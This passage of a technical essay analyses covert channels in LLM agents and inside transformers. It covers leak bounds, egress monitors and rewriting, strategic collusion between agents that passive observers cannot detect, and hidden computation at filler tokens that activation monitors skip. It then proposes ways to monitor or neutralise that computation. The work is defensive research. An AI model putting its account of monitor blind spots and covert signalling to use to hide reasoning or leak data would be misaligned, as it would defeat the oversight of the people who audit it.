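The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below $10^{-2}$, or 1 percent, for this result, but its list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$ percent, or 0.01 percent. The rate applies to each token, so a small change in it has a large effect on whole answers. Assuming independent errors, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain a token labelled dangerous at the 0.01 percent rate, compared with more than 99 percent at the 1 percent rate. The lower rate is more likely to be correct because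 the plots show false-positive rates in percent. Even at that rate, a company would need to combine evidence from many answers before accusing anyone, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to do that.

The verifier can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1 percent of messages contained hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of those messages.

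### What the scheme has to assume

The bound holds only if the verification server is honest, the logs are complete, and the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check and has no other way to send data out, such as the timing of messages. The attacker also must not control the random seed, because an attacker who could choose it could choose among answers that would all pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues allow outside attackers to choose seeds in their threat model but rule this out in their list of trust assumptions.

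The tests also used ordinary prompts. An attacker might find prompts that produce many more near-ties, and nobody has measured how much that would raise the limit.

The scheme protects weights much better than it protects small secrets such as passwords. Assuming that 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens, Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit of slightly over 0.02 bits per token when the receiver doesn't know the seed and the attacker has limited time to search for useful answers. At 0.02 bits per token, a terabyte of weights would take about 400 trillion tokens to leak, but a 64-bit key would take only 3,200.

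Recomputation also can't detect a message that the model's own weights produce, because the trusted copy would produce it too. It tests only whether the server ran the model correctly, and it doesn't address channels between positions within one model.

### A budget for each destination

Recomputation needs a trusted copy of the model and a record of every seed, which a company using someone else's model may not have. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) instead describes a monitor that sits between an AI agent and the outside world. It rewrites messages to remove places where data could be hidden, and keeps a capacity ledger for each destination.

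The ledger works like a bucket that refills at a fixed rate. The monitor estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry and subtracts them from the bucket, or delays or blocks the message if too few bits are left. Suppose the bucket holds 100 bits and gains 1 per second. A message that could carry 80 hidden bits leaves 20, so a second such message has to wait a minute. Over $t$ seconds, the destination can receive at most $100 + t$ hidden bits.

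This limits the total as well as the rate, so an operator could set the limit with a particular secret in mind. But the limit is only as reliable as the monitor's estimates. If the monitor counts a message as 5 bits when it carries 50, the true leak can be ten times the limit.

Metere tested the monitor against fifteen ways of hiding data in text, images, audio and message timing, and measured the mutual information between the hidden data and what a receiver could recover. It fell to zero for every channel except the average brightness of images, which the monitor could limit but not remove without ruining the pictures. These results are weaker than a capacity bound, which would have to hold for every possible code, not just the fifteen tested. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the monitor. In the threat model, an attacker controls what the agent tries to send but can't tamper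 with the monitor. Metere accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

A defence's effectiveness also depends on whether it acts on every message or only on those that look suspicious. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested rewriting against 104 hidden messages of one kind. Rewriting every response prevented full recovery of 103 messages. Rewriting only the responses that a detector flagged, at a setting chosen to keep false alarms low, prevented full recovery of only one. A more sensitive setting protected better but altered 35 of 104 clean responses. Limiting a channel for everyone can therefore work much better than trying to detect misuse, as long as users can accept changes to honest messages.

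### When a bound on leakage is not a bound on harm

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that capacity limits offer less protection when the sender can reason about what to leak. Nothing in particular leads a conventional program to pick the most damaging part of a customer's file, but an AI agent might recognise that one fact matters most, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the receiver would expect the same fact, the two don't have to use any capacity to agree on the topic, so one bit might be enough to leak it.

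According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage therefore supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough background knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The third condition is too weak as stated. The channel that flips one bit in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits, well below the 1 bit of entropy in an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact. Yet after a single use, the receiver can guess the fact correctly 90 percent of the time. Schroeder de Witt gives a better version elsewhere in the paper, requiring that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

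Detection may not help either. Schroeder de Witt cites results showing that capable agents can communicate in ways that no observer with realistic computing power could detect. These results require that the observer only read messages, not change them, and that the agents have suitable shared resources. The agents don't need a secret key if the channel has enough entropy. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often today's agents would meet these conditions.

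*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a passive observer can miss. In its test, an agent reads an incident report and tells another agent which of 16 routes to send it along. The report also contains a private bit that the second agent doesn't need. The paper proves that an observer can know the exact distribution of messages, and see every report routed correctly, without being able to tell whether the messages reveal that bit. The observer lacks a trusted record of the private data behind each message.

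Noninterference avoids this problem by comparing what a system does with and without the secret input. A passive observer can't make that comparison, but a designer can limit which messages an agent can send. When Pandey and colleagues replaced each message with a standard form of the route, the information left about a private bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 was at most twice the routing error rate. In their test, that limit was 0.028 bits, even if the two agents shared a secret key.

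With 0.028 bits, a receiver could guess the private bit correctly at most about 60 percent of the time. This meaningfully limits the harm a single message can do. The limit would weaken if the agent sent many messages about the same person, since $n$ messages could carry up to $n$ times as much information. The method also works only when the task needs a small, fixed set of messages, which rules out most conversations.

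Another approach defines steganography by its effect on decisions. Schroeder de Witt mentions work by Anwar and colleagues (2026) on detecting hidden communication from what happens afterwards. In a decision-theoretic definition, the amount of hidden content is how much better a receiver who can decode the message does at some task than one who can't. If the receiver who can decode it guesses a private yes-or-no fact correctly 90 percent of the time and the one who can't is right 50 percent of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points.

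This definition measures usefulness instead of bits, so a single damaging bit can score highly. It also doesn't require honest messages for comparison. But an auditor has to choose a task for which the hidden information matters and observe how someone who can decode it behaves. Schroeder de Witt adds that looking for such effects helps only if they become visible in time to prevent the harm.

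## Applying covert-channel analysis inside a transformer

An auditor could apply the same method to the token positions that a monitor does not read. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis for the positions within one sequence, so the matrix, calculations and tests below are new and untested, except where they draw on a named source.

Two existing lines of work come close to applying covert-channel analysis inside a transformer. The first, *Mirage* (2026), bounds leaks through a KV cache that several users share. A service can reply faster if another user has already sent the same opening text, so the delay can reveal what that user wrote. If the distributions of delays with and without a match overlap by 99 percent, one measurement reveals at most 0.01 bits about a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and 100 measurements reveal at most 0.63 bits.

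Theorists also count the bits that tokens exchange. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats groups of tokens as players who send one another messages of limited length over a fixed number of rounds. Its aim is to prove that some tasks are too hard for a transformer, not to determine what a monitor might miss.

### Sender, receiver and shared resource

Inside a transformer, the sender is any position that the monitor doesn't read, and the receiver is the position where the model produces its answer. The shared resource is the KV cache, because attention is the only way for one position to affect another. Sender and receiver are only roles here, since a dot has no aims and the same weights are applied at both positions.

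The matrix below adapts Kemmerer's method to a prompt that ends with filler and the word "Answer:". The last three columns show which positions each of three common kinds of monitor reads directly.

| Position | What can write to it | What can read it | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template tokens before the user's text | Fixed tokens before it | Every later position | No | Yes | No |
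| Words of the question | Earlier text | Every later position | No | Yes | No |
| Commas, full stops, line breaks | Earlier text | Every later position | No | Yes | No |
| Dots after the question | The question, earlier dots | Later dots, the answer | No | Yes | No |
| Last token of "Answer:" | Everything before it | The answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tokens of the answer | Everything before them | Later answer tokens | No | No | Yes |

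If the model writes the dots itself, they are part of the response, so both prompt monitors miss them. A monitor that removes template tokens or punctuation before averaging has more gaps than the table shows.

Kemmerer's method includes indirect reads, which also matter here because a "No" in the table means that the monitor depends on attention to bring the information to a position it reads.

In Kemmerer's method, analysts rule out flows between programs that are allowed to communicate. This step doesn't carry over to transformers, because every position in a prompt is allowed to communicate with later ones, so it would rule out the whole table. It makes more sense to rule out positions that can't hold information about the prompt, such as fixed template tokens at the start, and then look for positions that the model is known to use but the monitor doesn't read. For a last-token monitor,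 that leaves dots in DeepSeek V3, commas in Pythia-2.8b and line breaks in Gemma-3-27B.

### An upper bound for DeepSeek V3

DeepSeek (2024) describes the model's unusually compact cache in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Many transformers store separate keys and values for each attention head or group of heads. In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek V3 instead stores one vector of 512 numbers, from which all the heads get their keys and values, and a 64-number key that encodes position. At 16 bits per number, each token position can hold at most

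$$61 \times (512 + 64) \times 16 = 562{,}176 \text{ bits}$$

That is about 70 kilobytes, which matches the figure in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The same paper gives 327 kilobytes per token for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 kilobytes (about 4.1 million bits) for Llama-3.1 405B.

A number from 1 to 100 takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, so a single dot can hold at most about 85,000 such numbers. Excluding the first layer, where a dot's entries depend only on the token and its position, barely lowers this bound.

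We can get lower figures by assuming that the model can't use all 16 bits of each number. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026) reports that TurboQuant stores cached vectors at about 3 bits per number with negligible loss of accuracy. DeepSeek V3 might not tolerate this as well, because its cache is already compressed. A proof in *KV-PRM* (2026) uses a stricter count, in which each entry of the final-layer vector (7,168 entries in DeepSeek V3) has only three distinguishable values.

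| Assumption | Bits per position | Numbers from 1 to 100 that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per cached number | 562,176 | 85,000 |
| 3 bits per cached number | 105,408 | 16,000 |
| Three values per entry, final layer only | 11,361 | 1,700 |

Only the top row is a true upper bound, since the others depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

We can also limit the number of bits by counting how many the answer position can receive. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) derives a limit on what one layer can achieve from the product of the number of heads, the vector size and the precision. We can apply a simple version to DeepSeek V3, where attention adds one vector of 7,168 numbers to the answer position in each layer. At 16 bits per number, 61 layers can deliver at most 7 million bits, no matter how many dots there are. With 100 dots, this limit is an eighth of the sum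 of the dots' own limits, but still enough for a million numbers. Each further token that the model writes can receive another 7 million bits.

Experiments suggest that one position can supply a lot of information. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers trained a single input vector until it made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a chosen text of up to 1,568 tokens. The method also worked for nearly 800 random tokens, which the model couldn't have guessed from its knowledge of language. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) replies that such vectors may work by capturing attention and steering the model, without storing content that the model can use flexibly. Results from an optimised vector are also weak evidence of how much information a model would write to a comma on its own.

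### Why the prompt's own information doesn't give a useful limit

A cached vector is a fixed function of the tokens up to that point, so, as Magarshak points out, the cache contains no information that the text lacks. The bound is therefore much smaller for a narrow task. Brauer and colleagues built their sums of two facts from 100 chemical elements and set 10 aside for the worked examples. The remaining 90 make about 8,000 ordered pairs, so all the dots together can contain at most 13 bits about which question is in the prompt.

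Unfortunately, each dot probably already contains all 13 bits. A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that, in exact arithmetic, the vector at any one dot almost certainly identifies the question. The count is therefore the same whether a model relies on its dots or ignores them. The bound is also much larger for a realistic prompt. At Magarshak's typical 3.3 to 4.3 bits per token, a 1,000-token prompt contains roughly 3,300 to 4,300 bits.

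The hidden values that researchers have found at dots need about 7 bits each, so these bounds, at thousands or hundreds of thousands of bits, are too high to rule out anything of practical interest.

### Estimating what the model uses

Transplants could give a more useful number because they measure what reaches the output. On one-fact questions with 100 dots, DeepSeek V3 answered the question the transplanted dots came from 13 percent of the time. Suppose the answer to that question was equally likely to be any of 100 numbers, and the model's other responses revealed nothing about it. The output would then convey 0.13 × 6.6, or about 0.9 bits, compared with the 56 million bits that 100 dots could hold.

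That figure is crude because it considers only the model's top answer. A better experiment would go like this:

1. Choose one question to receive the transplants, and 100 others that differ from it only in the hidden number.
2. Transplant the dots from each of the 100 into the receiving question, and record the probability of every possible answer. An answer that rises from 96th to 11th place doesn't change the output, but it does change these probabilities.
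3. Calculate the mutual information between the hidden number and the answer, then find the mix of hidden numbers that makes it largest.
4. Repeat the test with the original question's cache replaced by an average, so that the answer position can't get the original number from there.

If researchers sample answers instead of recording probabilities, chance patterns will make the channel look larger than it is. Metere faced the same problem with agent messages and applied a standard statistical correction so that a channel that no longer worked would score zero.

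The result would be an estimate for one kind of content in one model, not an upper bound. The same dots might convey more on a different task, or over a longer answer in which later tokens continue to attend to them. The model might also store a copy of the same information elsewhere, which would make the dots seem less important than they are. Most importantly, an estimate from ordinary prompts doesn't bound what a model could do with the dots after training that rewarded it for using them.

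### Reading every position

The most direct remedy is to monitor every position. Saving DeepSeek V3's residual stream for later analysis would take about 0.87 megabytes per token across all layers, or 8.7 gigabytes for a 10,000-token transcript. The KV cache for the same transcript takes 0.7 gigabytes and is already in memory. It also contains everything available to later positions, so it may be better to monitor the cache instead.

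Simple live monitoring takes little computation. A linear probe at every layer needs about 437,000 multiplications per token, while the model uses about 37 billion parameters per token. Probes that compare positions with one another need more computation.

The bigger problem with reading every position is lost sensitivity. Suppose a hidden signal raises a probe's score by 4 standard deviations at one dot in one layer. A monitor that reads only that position can set a threshold that flags 5 percent of harmless texts and still catch 99 percent of the signals. A monitor that takes the highest score over 1,000 tokens and 61 layers has 61,000 chances of a false alarm. If the scores are independent, it has to raise its threshold from 1.6 to 4.8 standard deviations to keep the same false-alarm rate, and it then catches only about 21 percent of the signals. Real scores are correlated, which would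 reduce the loss, but reading everything isn't automatically better than reading a few well-chosen positions.

Monitors might also be able to narrow the search by attention head. In a large DINOv2 model, Fesser and colleagues found that some heads had a sink on nearly 80 percent of images, while neighbouring heads never had one. If language models have similarly specialised broadcasting heads, a monitor could read what those heads pass on, whichever token it comes from.

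### Removing filler

An operator can delete obvious filler from a prompt before the model processes it, which removes both the covert channel and the accuracy gained from it. On the equation problems, DeepSeek V3's accuracy would fall from 61 percent to about 31 percent. An operator who wants the model to reason in readable text would delete the filler in order to remove that gain.

If the model writes the filler itself, deleting it from the transcript afterwards doesn't change the answer, which was generated with the filler still in the cache. The operator would have to remove those positions from the cache before the answer begins. Existing software for shrinking caches wouldn't necessarily help. Magarshak describes methods that discard the entries least likely to affect later attention, and these would tend to keep any filler that the model attends to heavily.

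Scrambling the filler is a milder option that weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. On one-fact questions, Brauer and colleagues found that the model's accuracy was 72 percent with ordered filler, about 10 points lower with a count or alphabet in random order, and 54 percent without filler.

Removing tokens is much less attractive when they have a normal use. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that deleting all punctuation lowered the scores of the four models they tested by an average of 3.9 points on long texts, though part of that drop may be because the text was harder to read. An operator can't delete the ordinary prose that Claude Opus 4.5 used as filler without deleting the model's output.

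### Replacing the contents with constants

Another approach keeps the tokens but overwrites their cached vectors with averages taken over many prompts. The fifth dot, for example, then has the same vectors whatever the question is, so it carries no information about the question. Storing these averages takes only 70 kilobytes per position for DeepSeek V3.

The change in accuracy would also show how much the model had relied on those positions. For dots, researchers could compare accuracy on the same problems with normal dots, dots with constant vectors, and no dots. If dots with constant vectors did no better than no dots, the gain from normal dots would depend on content specific to the problem. If they kept most of the gain, the dots would be improving accuracy in some other way, and there would be less reason to monitor them.

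The loss in performance is likely to vary widely. Constants restored all of OpenCLIP's lost accuracy, but an average comma vector lowered Pythia-2.8b's score on film reviews by 19 points. Averages should also come from the same kind of position, because Fesser and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary value vector at a do-nothing sink would cause damage even if the sink had stored nothing.

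The overwriting has to happen before the information reaches another position. Chauhan and colleagues found that keeping only the full stops at layer 7 of GPT-2 was enough for high accuracy, and so was keeping only the question mark from that layer onwards. They suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark around that layer. Overwriting the full stops only after layer 7 would be too late.

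Replacing activations with a constant works best at positions that play the same role in every prompt, such as template tokens. The average activation over all commas is a poor substitute for the activation at a particular comma.

### Noise and lower precision

Security engineers often slow a channel by adding noise. If a cached number has signal power $S$ and the noise has power $N$, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives a capacity of

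$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right) \text{ bits}$$

With noise as strong as the signal, each number can carry half a bit. DeepSeek V3 caches 35,136 numbers per position, so one dot could still carry 17,568 bits. Getting below 7 bits would take noise with about 3,600 times the power of the signal. At that level the position is useless to the model, and replacing the cached numbers with a constant would remove the information without making the model's answers more random.

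Lower precision has a similar problem. Going from 16 to 3 bits per number shrinks the raw bound by a factor of 5.3, apparently with little loss of accuracy. But if the model still works almost as well, most of the information it was using has probably survived, including any hidden steps. Brauer and colleagues found that filler still helped when they compressed DeepSeek V3's weights to 4 bits. But their version kept the weights that produce the cached vectors at 16 bits, so the experiment didn't test a coarser cache.

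Theory gives only weak guarantees here. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) considers a small transformer, with one head and one-number values, deciding whether two strings of $m$ bits are equal. With $p$ bits of precision, only $2p$ bits can pass between the two halves of its input, so it needs $p \ge m/2$. For 7-bit strings, that rules out only precisions below 3.5 bits, and real models can use thousands of numbers to carry the information.

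### Registers that a monitor reads

Registers could move hidden computation to a few known positions, as they moved the sinks in DINOv2, and a monitor could then concentrate on those positions. The main drawback is that a company has to train the model with registers, or at least retrain it.

In a language model, the registers would have to come after the text they are meant to summarise, because a position can't attend to later tokens. The model also wouldn't have to use them, and could still store some results at commas or dots, particularly if training penalised it for what the monitor found in the registers.

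A stricter design would block the answer position from attending to filler and punctuation, leaving registers as the only route for what those tokens store. *Sep-Latent* offers some evidence that restricting attention can shift where a model stores results, since reducing attention to ordinary words pushed small models to store them at separators. The designer could also limit each register to one of, say, 128 symbols, so that it could pass on at most 7 bits. The model would probably do worse on tasks that need more than that, but nobody has measured by how much.

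Even then, the symbols might mean nothing to a reader, although small messages are easier to log and study. Redwood Research discusses a related problem with opaque serial depth, its measure of hidden sequential reasoning. Under one definition it considers, a model that reasons in small, discrete but meaningless tokens would have the same low depth as one that reasons in English.

### Where the analogy fails

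An operating system is supposed to keep certain programs apart, while a transformer is useful because its positions share information. Full noninterference would require the model's answer to stay the same regardless of the earlier text. Replacing activations with constants can achieve noninterference for dots alone, but doing the same to commas would remove information that some models need for ordinary reading.

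The answer position also has direct access to the secret. In Lampson's example, the supplier learns the salaries only when the payroll program leaks them, whereas in DeepSeek V3 the answer position can attend directly to "tungsten" and "carbon". The dots provide the results of work the model has already done, such as looking up 74 and 6. The question and the model's weights determine these numbers, so in information terms they add nothing to the question. Channel capacity therefore can't measure what makes filler useful.

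Opaque serial depth, the measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), counts sequential steps instead of bits. But it largely leaves out the parallel computation that filler dots add, so neither serial depth nor a count of bits measures what filler provides.

Finally, a channel's capacity does not measure how much harm it can do. One bit is enough to represent whether the model is in a test, or whether to obey an instruction hidden in a web page. Given the bounds above, limiting the channel to 7 bits per answer would be a remarkable engineering achievement, but 7 bits can still specify any one of 128 plans.

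A narrower version of noninterference might be more useful. An auditor could choose one decision, such as whether an agent sends an email, and run the same request many times, replacing the dots' vectors with ones from other prompts. If the decision changes, something stored at the dots can influence it, and the auditor has a reason to monitor them. If it never changes, the dots probably don't affect that decision for similar requests, though the test could miss an influence that appears only in prompts the auditor didn't try.
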